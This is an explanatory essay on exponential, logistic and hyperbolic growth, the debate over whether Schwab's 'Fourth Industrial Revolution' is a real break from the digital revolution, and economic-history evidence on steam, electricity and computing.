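# Exponential growth, the Fourth Industrial Revolution and how to recognise a technological break

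## What does it mean to say that technology grows exponentially?

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is a name for a wave of technological change in which digital, physical and biological technologies merge and reshape the economy. Klaus Schwab, founder and executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, brought the name into wide use in January 2016, when it was the theme of the Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2016) dates its start to the turn of the century. An article by Schwab, dated 14 January 2016, opens by predicting a transformation unlike anything humankind has known.

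Schwab counts three industrial revolutions before the present one. The first, from about 1760 to around 1840, brought the steam engine, railways and mechanical production. The second, from the late 19th century into the early 20th, brought electricity, the assembly line and mass production. The third began in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers, followed by personal computers and then the internet.

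Some academics regard the newer technologies as simply part of the third revolution. Schwab knew of this objection and gave three reasons for counting a fourth: velocity, scope and systems impact. On velocity, he wrote that this revolution is "evolving at an exponential rather than linear pace", because the world is deeply interconnected and because new technology begets newer and more capable technology. Scope, or "breadth and depth", means that many technologies combine and change who people are as well as what they do. Systems impact is the transformation of whole countries, companies and industries. Scope and systems impact are hard to quantify, but velocity is a claim about the shape of a curve, for which mathematics has exact terms.

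### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. The formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b the amount added per period and t the time. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty. Its percentage growth rate falls each year, from 10% in the first year to about 5% in the tenth.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. The formula is y = a·e^(gt), where e is 2.718... and g is the growth rate. The gain at any moment is g times the current level, so the quantity grows by larger amounts as it gets larger. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year reaches 259 after ten years and 673 after twenty. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 / g. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications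 (1, 10, 100, 1,000), exponential growth is a straight line.

By this definition, exponential growth can be slow. *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006), a complaint about the loose use of the word, points out that a quantity multiplied each period by the same number, barely above 1, grows exponentially but very slowly for a long time. It also notes that two data points, a small one before and a large one after, fit almost any function equally well. Calling growth exponential therefore requires a series of measurements.

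An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a limit. The most common version is the logistic curve, y = K / (1 + c·e^(−gt)), where K is the limit, c fixes the starting level and g is the growth rate. For example, a quantity might start at 10, with a limit of 1,000 and a growth rate that would double it every year if there were no limit. It would reach 20, 39 and 75 in the first three years, compared with 20, 40 and 80 for pure doubling. By year 10 it would reach 912, compared with 10,240. In the early years, ordinary measurement error would make the two curves impossible to tell apart. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the difficulty this creates for forecasters, who have to estimate the strength of a braking term that may not yet be visible in the data.

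Hyperbolic growth is faster than any exponential. Its simplest form is y = C / (T − t), where y would reach infinity at the finite date T. With C = 1,000 and T = 100, y starts at 10 and takes 50 years to reach 20, then 25 years to reach 40, then 12.5 years to reach 80. The growth rate is 1% a year at the start, 2% at year 50 and 4% at year 75.

World population once followed such a curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted one to 24 population estimates covering two thousand years, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take about five years. A month before that date, world population stood at about 8.3 billion. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), population growth peaked in the early 1960s, so the formula stopped working almost as soon as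 it was published. It was still a reasonable description of the past, which shows that a curve can fit centuries of data and be a poor guide to the next decade. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found very slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, then a hyperbolic phase from around 1700 that pointed to 2030.

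### An ordinary growth rate is already exponential

An economy that grows by 2% a year, a modest rate for a rich country, doubles in about 35 years (0.693 / 0.02). If it starts at 100, it reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. It gains 2 units in the first year and 4 in the thirty-sixth, though its growth rate has stayed the same. This is exponential growth in the technical sense, and most people would also call it a steady trend.

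In a January 2016 reply in Slate, published within days of the Davos meeting, Elizabeth Garbee wrote that exponential growth rates are "nothing special", since they arise whenever a system grows by a constant fraction, and so they cannot distinguish one industrial revolution from another. Garbee also traced the history of the phrase. Albert Carr wrote of a "fourth industrial revolution" in modern communications in 1940, and others later applied the label to atomic energy (1948), electronics (1955), computers (the 1970s) and information technology (1984). This history gives some reason to doubt the slogan, but it is a weaker argument than the mathematical one, because five premature announcements do not make a sixth one false.

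Schwab's contrast works only if the earlier revolutions were linear. Richard Jones's blog post *The fourth industrial revolution – this time it's exponential!* disputes this with examples from the historian of technology John Lienhard: the efficiency of steam engines grew exponentially between about 1750 and 1850, the accuracy of mechanical clocks between 1400 and 1900, and refrigeration between 1860 and 1940. Schwab's own explanation also fits these cases. Better machine tools made better steam engines, which helped to make better machine tools. The shape of the curve does not by itself show what keeps such a process going or how long it will last.

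Schwab can be read more charitably. Elsewhere in the book, he says that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread around the world in less than a decade. Here he is claiming that the rate is higher now, which could be true whether or not anything is "exponential". In terms of the formula, the present would be distinct only if g had changed.

### Why an exponential curve has no knee

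Many accounts of rapid change place the present at the "knee" of a curve, where a long flat stretch turns sharply upward. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts a technological "singularity" around 2045, wrote of exponential growth that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes that sentence and argues that exponential curves have no knees, because they look the same at every scale.

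The knee where an exponential curve seems to take off depends on the frame of the chart. Moving s years along the curve a·e^(gt) multiplies its value by e^(gs), wherever you start, so every stretch of the curve is a vertically enlarged copy of any earlier stretch of the same length. If a curve seems to take off when it reaches a tenth of the chart's height, and the chart is just tall enough for the last value, the knee appears ln 10 / g years before the right-hand edge. At 2% growth, that is 115 years. A chart ending in 1900 therefore has its knee at about 1785, while a chart of the same economy ending in 2000 has it at about 1885.

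Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Even very slow growth produces a knee. *J curve*, a teaching page from Portland State University, plots a population that grows by 0.22% a year for 7,000 years, doubling about once every three centuries, and the curve is a dramatic J on ordinary axes.

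Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve always looks nearly vertical at the date where the chart ends, so a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, and does not require anything to become infinite. This reply does not address Kelly's point that the steep part of the curve moves with the chart's end date. In the current debate about artificial intelligence, Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, concedes that the curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve, even though he runs OpenAI, a company with an interest in making the present seem dramatic.

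Unlike exponential curves, S-curves have landmarks. A logistic curve has a ceiling, and its yearly gains rise until it reaches half that ceiling, then shrink. Modis holds that all natural growth is ultimately logistic, and tried to work out where on such a curve a knee usually falls. Modis places the knee of world population in 1950, at 28% of an assumed ceiling of 9 billion, while some historians of the population explosion place it in the mid-17th century, at 8%. Since observers can place the knee of the same curve three centuries apart, its position seems to depend on the observer.

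### How people misjudge exponential curves

Psychologists have found that most people underestimate exponential growth, an error known as exponential growth bias. In a much-cited 1975 experiment, 90% of the participants guessed less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that this experiment was flawed, so it is better to rely on newer studies.

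In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) questioned 227 Swiss university students in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. One group estimated how many infections a country would have after 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the group guessed too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day, with no compounding, gives about 8,600. A second group was told instead that infections double every three days, which describes the same growth. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. More than four-fifths of each group expected the other participants to guess too low, so ignorance of the bias does not explain the errors.

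The choice of axis also matters, because a logarithmic scale can make growth easier to compare but values harder to read. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students in Vilnius the same invented epidemic on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of students with the logarithmic chart answered correctly, compared with 60% of those with the linear one. When asked to read a value off the chart, only 42% answered correctly on the logarithmic scale, compared with 86% on the linear. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, likewise found that people underestimated growth most on linear scales, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced.

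These findings bear on Schwab's claim. People who expect next year's gain to equal last year's will be repeatedly surprised by steady exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every year, repeating the latest gain for five years predicts a level 3.5 times today's, but the true figure is 32 times. Because this surprise occurs even when the growth rate is constant, a widespread feeling that things have suddenly sped up is poor evidence that the growth rate has risen.

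### Three ways to depart from a trend

Better evidence requires a comparison with the old rate. Suppose some measure of a technology's performance starts at 100 in year 0 and grows by 10% a year, reaching 161 in year 5. The table shows four ways this made-up series could continue.

| Year | Trend growth (10% a year) | Level jump | Slope change | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 161 | 161 | 161 |
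| 6 | 177 | 266 | 193 | 182 |
| 7 | 195 | 292 | 232 | 211 |
| 8 | 214 | 322 | 278 | 251 |
| 9 | 236 | 354 | 334 | 306 |
| 10 | 259 | 389 | 401 | 383 |
| 15 | 418 | 627 | 997 | 1,651 |

Trend growth is growth that continues at the old rate, whether that rate is high or low. It is exponential, so Schwab's phrase about an exponential pace applies to this column as much as to any other.

A level jump is a one-off gain above the trend, after which growth resumes at the old rate. Here an invention in year 6 adds 50% on top of the usual 10%, and the series then stays 50% above its old path. At 10% a year, that is a constant lead of ln 1.5 / ln 1.1, or 4.3 years of ordinary progress.

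A slope change is a lasting move to a new growth rate, in this case 20%. In year 6 the series is only 9% above trend, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But each year now brings as much progress as 1.9 years did at the old rate, and by year 15 the series is at more than double the trend.

Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. In the last column, it is 13% in year 6 and rises by three points a year, to 25% in year 10 and 40% in year 15. The word "accelerating" often leaves unclear whether growth is superexponential or ordinary exponential. Altman's expectation that technological progress will "keep accelerating" could mean that the amount gained each year will rise, as it does in all exponential growth, or that the percentage rate will rise, as it does only in superexponential growth.

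In year 10, the value is 389 after the level jump, 401 after the slope change and 383 under superexponential growth. Someone who knew only the values for years 5 and 10 could tell that progress had beaten the trend but not which of the three had happened, even though the highest forecast for year 15 is more than two and a half times the lowest. The yearly growth rates distinguish them sooner. Growth is 65% for one year and then 10% again for the level jump, a constant 20% for the slope change, and steadily rising for superexponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, the level jump is a step between two parallel lines, the slope change is a kink, and superexponential growth is a curve that bends upward.

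Economists call a jump in level, a change in slope, or both together a structural break or trend break. Superexponential growth departs from an exponential trend, but it does not necessarily involve a break, because a quantity can speed up according to one fixed formula for centuries. World population did this, so its rising growth rate was the established pattern. That pattern broke in the 1960s, when growth began to slow.

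## Is the Fourth Industrial Revolution a break from the digital revolution?

To count as a break, Schwab's revolution must depart from the digital trend that began in the 1960s. Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, makes the fullest argument that no such break has happened. He defines an industrial revolution, examines the technologies that people attribute to the fourth one, and concludes that they all belong to the third.

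### Moll's five criteria

Historians commonly treat the First Industrial Revolution as the model for the others, so *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Moll, 2022) takes its definition of an industrial revolution from it. Moll describes Britain between 1760 and 1850 as a society that changed at every level. Workers left cottage industries to tend large machines at the factory's pace. The owners of those machines grew rich, and a working class formed in opposition to them. Families crowded into towns without sewers or clean water. Slave plantations in the American South supplied more than 80% of the raw cotton that British mills used.

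Moll draws five conditions from this history, which also appear in his earlier article *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*:

- a technological revolution
- a transformation of the labour process, meaning what workers actually do
- a change in relations between workers and employers
- new forms of community and social life
- a change in the world economy and in who holds power in it

An industrial revolution has to meet all five criteria. Moll finds that the second (1865–1914) and the third (from 1969) met them, but that the years from 1915 to 1965 did not, despite the inventions of two world wars. He quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that the wars brought "an acceleration of change rather than a transformation". By this definition, even a lasting rise in the rate of technical progress would not count as an industrial revolution unless society changed with it.

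### The technology check

To find out what people mean by the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Moll searched the phrase on Google and Google Scholar in 2020 and again in 2021. He went through more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles, noted every technology they named, and then traced the history of the most popular ones. Moll (2023), in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, gives these ancestors, among others:

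| Technology | Earlier form |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A research field that began in the 1950s |
| Machine learning | A draughts-playing program from the 1950s; the Perceptron, an early neural network, from 1957 |
| Robotics | A digitally programmed robot in a Connecticut foundry, 1961 |
| Internet of things (devices that exchange data without human help) | A networked drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon University, early 1980s |
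| Cyber-physical systems (computers that steer physical processes) | Norbert Wiener's work on self-aiming anti-aircraft guns, Second World War |
| Big data | Relational databases, 1970s |
| Blockchain | A scheme for a secure chain of time-stamped blocks, 1991 |

3D printing, which also often appears on these lists, is at least as old. Hideo Kodama described a working system in Nagoya in 1981, according to Martinelli, Mina and Moggi's *The enabling technologies of industry 4.0* (Industrial and Corporate Change, 2021).

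Schwab's claim is about technologies combining, so tracing each technology's origins separately does not answer it. Moll replies that technologies combine in every period. For example, steam engines drove spinning machines, and robotics merged with machine learning in the 1980s. He also finds that Schwab's language does not match his examples, which include the Uber app, the Apple Watch, sensors in water pipes and a shirt that measures breathing.

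Moll reports large changes on the social criteria but dates their start to the digital revolution. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, middle-skill jobs fell from 42% of employment in 2000 to 32% in 2019, and trade union membership fell from 30% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2019. Automation and offshoring had started both trends well before 2016, so Moll treats them as a deepening of the digital revolution.

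### Where the argument is weak

A definition drawn from one case may turn features specific to that case into requirements for all the others. Moll mostly avoids this by wording his conditions broadly, and his verdict on 1915–1965 shows that they can still exclude a period. Critics are not the only ones who apply this strict a standard. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Shaping A New Era*, an article in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs that adopts Schwab's term, also ties industrial revolutions to "broader social transformation".

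The conditions lack thresholds. Moll deliberately prefers detailed historical narrative to an explicit model, so his method doesn't specify how much work or social life must change. One historian could read the fall in union membership as the late stage of an old trend, while another could read it as a transformation of workplace relations.

Moll quotes the historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote in 1922 that the Industrial Revolution earned its name because the change was fundamental "when accomplished". That standard works only in hindsight. Someone who applied the five criteria in 1975, six years after Moll's starting date for the digital revolution, would probably have found little sign of it in most homes and workplaces. Moll's evidence is therefore better support for the claim that no fourth revolution had happened by 2022 than for the claim that none was beginning. The same reasoning counts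 against Schwab, who declared a fourth revolution in 2016, before its outcome could be known.

The technology check has a deeper fault, because a technology can begin decades before the revolution it belongs to. Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s and Wiener's gun-aiming research in the 1940s, both within the half-century in which Moll says no industrial revolution took place. He still assigns them to the third revolution, which began in 1969, so early origins alone cannot exclude a technology from a fourth. Similarly, Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, about half a century before the First Industrial Revolution began.

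Moll's article on the technologies appeared on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the journal had accepted it the previous July. ChatGPT would probably not have changed his verdict on AI, because it is a neural network running on semiconductor chips and so its ancestry leads back to the Perceptron. Any later system built this way would have the same ancestry, however capable it was, so ancestry cannot show whether AI has changed anything. Moll did judge the capability of driverless cars, which he described as not ready for public roads. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The criteria for work and social life are the ones that newer AI could meet or fail.

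### Rifkin's objection

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and work, raised a different objection in January 2016, before the Davos meeting opened. In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, he accepted that change was fast, broad and systemic, but denied that this justified calling it a new revolution. Digital technology turns sounds, images, physical processes and biological systems into information that networks can carry and recombine. Digitalisation therefore blurs the line between the physical, digital and biological by its nature, and had done so for decades. Rifkin attributed the speed, scope and impact of change to this interconnection and to the continuous exponential fall in the cost of digital technology, so he was describing an existing growth rate that had continued.

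Rifkin had a stake in the matter because he wrote the 2011 book *The Third Industrial Revolution*. His argument is still stronger than Moll's genealogy, because he identifies a mechanism and uses it to explain Schwab's observations. But the same mechanism can have very different effects at different costs. Cheaper computing made spreadsheets possible and, decades later, the training of large neural networks, and the two need not be equally important just because they share a cause.

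### The case for something new

Schwab's best argument is that the new technologies "build on and amplify each other", which would matter if the effect were unusually strong. If better AI speeds up the design of materials, better materials make better chips, and better chips make better AI, then progress in each field would speed up progress in the others, and the whole group could improve faster than its past trend. Technologies have always combined, as Moll points out, but the links between them could have grown stronger. Supporters of Schwab's argument have to show that this has happened, and listing the technologies is not enough.

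The other argument is that machines have begun to take over cognitive work. Rifkin was already writing in 1995 about computers that displaced office workers and managers, but the kind of cognitive work has changed since then. A conventional program follows rules that a person has written down, so it can do a task only if someone can state the rules. According to Moll's own history, people had to program robots by hand for every task until the late 1970s. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, so it can do tasks that nobody knows how to specify, such as recognising a face or writing a readable paragraph. The technique is decades old but has only recently become widely useful. Machine learning is therefore the best candidate for a real difference within digital technology, though this does not establish how large the difference is.

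### What patents show

Patents offer a more systematic test, because each one cites the earlier inventions it builds on. Economists use these citations to look for general-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, which keep improving, spread to many industries and prompt further invention there.

Worldwide patent filings in smart connected objects, a category that includes the internet of things, big data, 5G and AI, grew by almost 20% a year between 2010 and 2018, nearly five times the average for all fields, according to the European Patent Office's *Innovation in smart connected objects accelerating fast worldwide, new patent data shows*. This growth is weak evidence of a break, because if researchers select fields for being fashionable, those fields will usually beat the average. As quoted in IPWatchdog's *EPO Study Examines Trends in Fourth Industrial Revolution Technologies*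 (2020), the Office calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution a "radical step" but defines it as the full integration of information and communication technologies into factories, homes, vehicles and infrastructure, which could equally describe the completion of the digital revolution.

Two studies in Industrial and Corporate Change examined the citations instead. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Is the fourth industrial revolution a continuation of the third industrial revolution*, used US patents to compare the two groups of technologies. They measured originality (how many different fields a patent draws on), generality (how many different fields later draw on it), reliance on science, and cycle time (which is longer when patents cite older technology).

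When Lee and Lee adjusted for trends across all patents, the differences between the newer technologies and earlier ones became insignificant or changed sign. Before the adjustment, the newer technologies scored higher on originality, were closer to science and had longer cycle times, but patents of every kind had been moving in that direction. To take invented numbers, an originality score of 0.5 is high compared with an average of 0.3 for the 1980s, but not if the average for the 2010s is also 0.5.

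They also found that the newer technologies, including AI, influenced a narrower range of fields than the digital technologies had, and that their citations were still to digital-era or older inventions. The digital technologies had relied less on earlier inventions. This is the most useful finding for the dispute because it shows that the method can detect a break. They found a break at the start of the digital revolution but not at the start of the supposed Fourth Industrial Revolution.

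Martinelli and colleagues asked whether robotics, AI, 3D printing, the internet of things, big data and cloud computing behaved like general-purpose technologies. They collected 61,772 US patents filed in these six fields between 1990 and 2014. Where possible, they matched each patent with up to five patents from outside the six fields that had the same main technical class, grant year and type of owner. Their generality score runs from 0, when all later citations to a patent come from one class, to 1, when they are spread evenly across classes. The originality score measures the same spread among the patents that an invention cites. Longevity is the time between a patent's grant and its latest citations.

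On average, the six technologies were slightly less general and less original than their matches, by about 0.008 and 0.011 respectively with other patent characteristics held constant. Differences this small are statistically significant largely because the comparison covers some 324,000 patents, so they deserve little weight. The six stayed in use a little over five months longer. Individually, big data was more general than its matches, and both big data and AI were more original. The article concludes that the evidence so far pointed to a continuation, or perhaps an amplification, of the third revolution, and that big data and AI were the most likely future general-purpose technologies.

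Lee and Lee found the newer technologies more original and more general than the average technology of the 2010s, while Martinelli and colleagues found them less original and less general than similar patents. These findings appear to conflict, probably because the comparison groups differ. Martinelli and colleagues matched patents by technical class, which compares an AI patent mainly with other computing patents. This is a hard standard, and it would miss a change that affected computing as a whole.

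The citations also bear on Schwab's idea of fusion. In AI, robotics and 3D printing, well over 70% of the citations that Martinelli and colleagues traced among the six fields stayed within the same field. Robotics and 3D printing drew on increasingly similar knowledge, but their uses moved away from those of the other four fields. But the share of patenting companies active in more than one of the six fields rose from 35% in 1990–1995 to 41% in 2010–2014. None of the six is a biotechnology, so this study cannot test the biological part of Schwab's claim.

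In these records, the strongest sign of continuity is that AI, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things all drew mainly on computer and communications equipment. IBM was also among the top four AI patent holders at both the beginning and the end of the period. The pace of patenting was less continuous. Across the six fields, growth averaged 3% a year in 2001–2005, 9% in 2006–2010 and 24% in 2011–2014. For AI, the corresponding figures were −2%, 8% and 24%. Patenting can speed up because of more money or a change in legal strategy as well as better inventions, but we would not expect this change of rate if the digital trend were unbroken.

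These patents stop in 2014, three years before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They are therefore good evidence against the revolution that Schwab announced in 2016, but much weaker evidence about the AI that followed.

### The phrase as ideology

Some critics are more concerned with the purpose of the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" than with whether such a revolution exists. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology* (Moll, 2022, tripleC) argues that the phrase protects the interests of global elites by presenting their preferred economic order as technological progress. Moll describes a standard speech in which the speaker lists 7 to 15 impressive technologies, declares that their convergence is unprecedented, and predicts that they will transform every part of life. The speaker then invokes the earlier industrial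 revolutions, naming one or two core technologies for each.

Moll's best evidence concerns jobs. In 2016, Schwab expected the effect of automation to fall somewhere between mass unemployment and a new era of prosperity. Two years later, the World Economic Forum forecast that 75 million jobs would disappear and 133 million new ones would appear, a net gain of 58 million. Moll traces these figures to interviews with senior managers about their own companies' plans, a poor sample for projecting worldwide employment. He also quotes Alison Gillwald, a South African digital policy researcher, who says that the Forum's blueprints fill a vacuum in countries that have not invested in working out what future they want.

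In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* (Technology and Society, 2021), Chris Barton argues that the case for a fourth industrial revolution is circular. Advocates assume a revolution is under way, call the technologies that thrive in it revolutionary, and then cite those technologies as proof of the revolution. Barton's example is ride-sharing, which Schwab praised for providing transport to people without cars. Buses had long done the same, but advocates don't list them among the technologies of the future.

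The language used to describe the Fourth Industrial Revolution is also older than its technologies. *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (Atkinson, 2021), a set of slides, quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that current changes were "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution". Toffler's wording was much like Schwab's, but he was writing near the start of the digital revolution, so he may have been partly right.

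The ideology critique gives good reason not to treat the phrase's popularity as evidence that a fourth revolution is happening. The phrase spread from a meeting of powerful people, and governments and consultants had uses for it whether or not it was accurate. But a claim can serve its author's interests and still be true. In the tripleC article, Moll treats it as established that no fourth revolution is happening and asks why people believe in one. The article therefore adds no support to that premise, which still rests on the evidence about technology and society.

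## Did earlier industrial revolutions break the trend of economic growth?

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a technological break, so national growth rates should show one, and economists once thought they did. Growth more than doubles around 1800 in figures based on the estimates of national output in Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth* (1962). The American economic historian W. W. Rostow called this kind of sudden transition a take-off.

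From the early 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated British output and found much slower growth than earlier estimates had. The table shows three generations of estimates. The middle rows come from *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) and the others from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress.

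| Estimate | Period | Output growth (% a year) | Total factor productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Deane and Cole | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Crafts's first revision | 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| | 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Newer data | 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| | 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.27 |
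| | 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| | 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 0.46 |

Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to remove inflation from their figures, which exaggerated growth in the early 19th century. In the newer data, output growth still rises from under 1% a year to almost 2.4%, but the rise takes about 70 years and has no obvious starting date. Much of the growth came from a larger workforce. Between 1800 and 1830, hours worked grew by 1.33% a year and output per hour by only 0.29%. Output per hour did not grow by 2% a year until 1856–1873, almost ninety years after James Watt's improved steam engine of 1769.

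### A fast industry in a slow economy

A technology's direct effect on national productivity is roughly its own rate of improvement multiplied by its share of the economy. Crafts estimates that the productivity of steam engines grew quickly between 1760 and 1800, by 6.7% a year. But steam engines made up about 0.04% of national output, so they added only 0.003 percentage points a year to national growth. Including investment in new engines, steam's contribution stayed below 0.01 points a year until 1830, then reached 0.24 points a year in 1830–1860, mostly because of railways.

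For decades, most of the economy used little or no steam power. Britain had about 160,000 steam horsepower in 1830, compared with 1.7 million in 1870 and 9.65 million in 1907. Water power remained cheaper for most textile mills until the 1830s, and farming and most services hardly used steam. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

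The revised figures still show a break, though a smaller and slower one. Labour productivity grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860, just under half a percentage point faster than between 1700 and 1780. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways together contributed 0.46 points, almost the whole increase. Crafts therefore still regards the Industrial Revolution as a historical discontinuity that innovation can explain.

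A sharp change in one industry looks gradual in the national total. Suppose a new industry makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 10% a year, while the rest grows by 1%. The whole economy grows by 1.09% in the first year, 1.7% after 25 years and 4.8% after 50. Its growth accelerates throughout, even though neither part's growth rate changes, because the new industry becomes a larger share of the economy. Someone watching only the total would see slow superexponential growth and couldn't tell when the new industry appeared.

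### When English productivity began to grow

The figures for the 18th century also leave open whether growth was new at that time. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity back to 1250 from two series that survive in unusually good condition, real wages and population. Their simplest model is

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

where W is the real wage, A productivity, Z the fixed amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a measure of how strongly crowding lowers wages. If productivity doesn't change, more people on the same land means lower pay. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630 the population had recovered and wages had fallen back, which put England almost exactly where it had been in 1300. Productivity can hardly have grown in between. During the 17th century, however,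 wages began to rise relative to what the old relationship predicted for a given population.

Using a fuller version of this model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The two positive rates equal about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, or doubling times of about 350 and 140 years. The first increase in growth, around 1600, came more than a century before the first working steam engine. They suggest looking for its causes in printing and literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism or the growth of international trade.

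The estimated size of the second change depends on how the model treats land. Steam power made the supply of energy much less dependent on land, so Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land fall after 1760, at a speed they infer from land rents. When they hold it fixed instead, they find a much larger break in 1810. They use the same wage and population data in both versions, but change how much of the faster growth they attribute to productivity rather than to England's declining dependence on land.

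Their method also assumes that employers paid workers the value of what an extra worker produced, a strong assumption for medieval England. A rival series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows English productivity no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find it 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. But their growth rates for the 18th and 19th centuries are close to the newer ones in the table, which come from quite different data. This agreement makes a small, early acceleration more credible.

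### Electricity and the forty-year delay

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Only about 3% of American homes had electric light by then. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this history to explain why measured productivity was barely growing in the 1980s even though computers were spreading quickly.

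Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, traced the slow gains from electricity to the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working plant to do this, and architects and managers had to learn the new designs, so most of the gains came in the 1920s.

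To put the delay in perspective, Crafts calculates how much each technology added to growth in output per hour. The figures for computing use estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Country and period | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1830 | under 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–1860 | 0.24 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
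| Computing | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.61 |
| Computing | United States, 1991–1995 | 0.74 |
| Computing | United States, 1996–1999 | 1.45 |

By this measure, electricity produced benefits faster than steam, and computing faster still. The forty-year lag David described is therefore a poor rule of thumb for the next technology.

Neither electricity nor computing visibly changed the growth rate of American income per person. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* treats this near-constant rate as one of the facts that any theory of growth has to explain. Each new technology may have made up for the fading effects of older ones, in which case even very important inventions were needed just to keep growth steady.

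American productivity grew less steadily. Total factor productivity grew by 0.4% a year in 1855–1890, 1.3% in 1890–1905 and 1.5% in 1905–1927, according to estimates by Moses Abramovitz and David that Crafts cites. Income per person also depends on how many people work, for how long and with how much capital, so it can grow at a fairly steady rate while productivity growth speeds up or slows down. Anyone claiming that a technology did or did not break the trend therefore has to specify which series they mean.

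### Gordon's case for the second revolution

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the second industrial revolution mattered far more than the third. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life in the century after 1870. Many of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses or bringing clean water indoors, could happen only once. Computing, in Gordon's view, transformed a narrower set of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and the handling of information, and it raised American productivity growth for only about a decade, from the mid-1990s.

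Output per hour fits this account fairly well. In American business outside farming, it grew by 2.15% a year in 1899–1929, 1.37% in 1974–1990, 1.53% in 1991–1995 and 2.57% in 1996–1999. The faster growth of the late 1990s faded after 2004, so computing's clearest effect on productivity looks more like a one-time rise in its level, spread over a decade, than a change in its trend growth rate.

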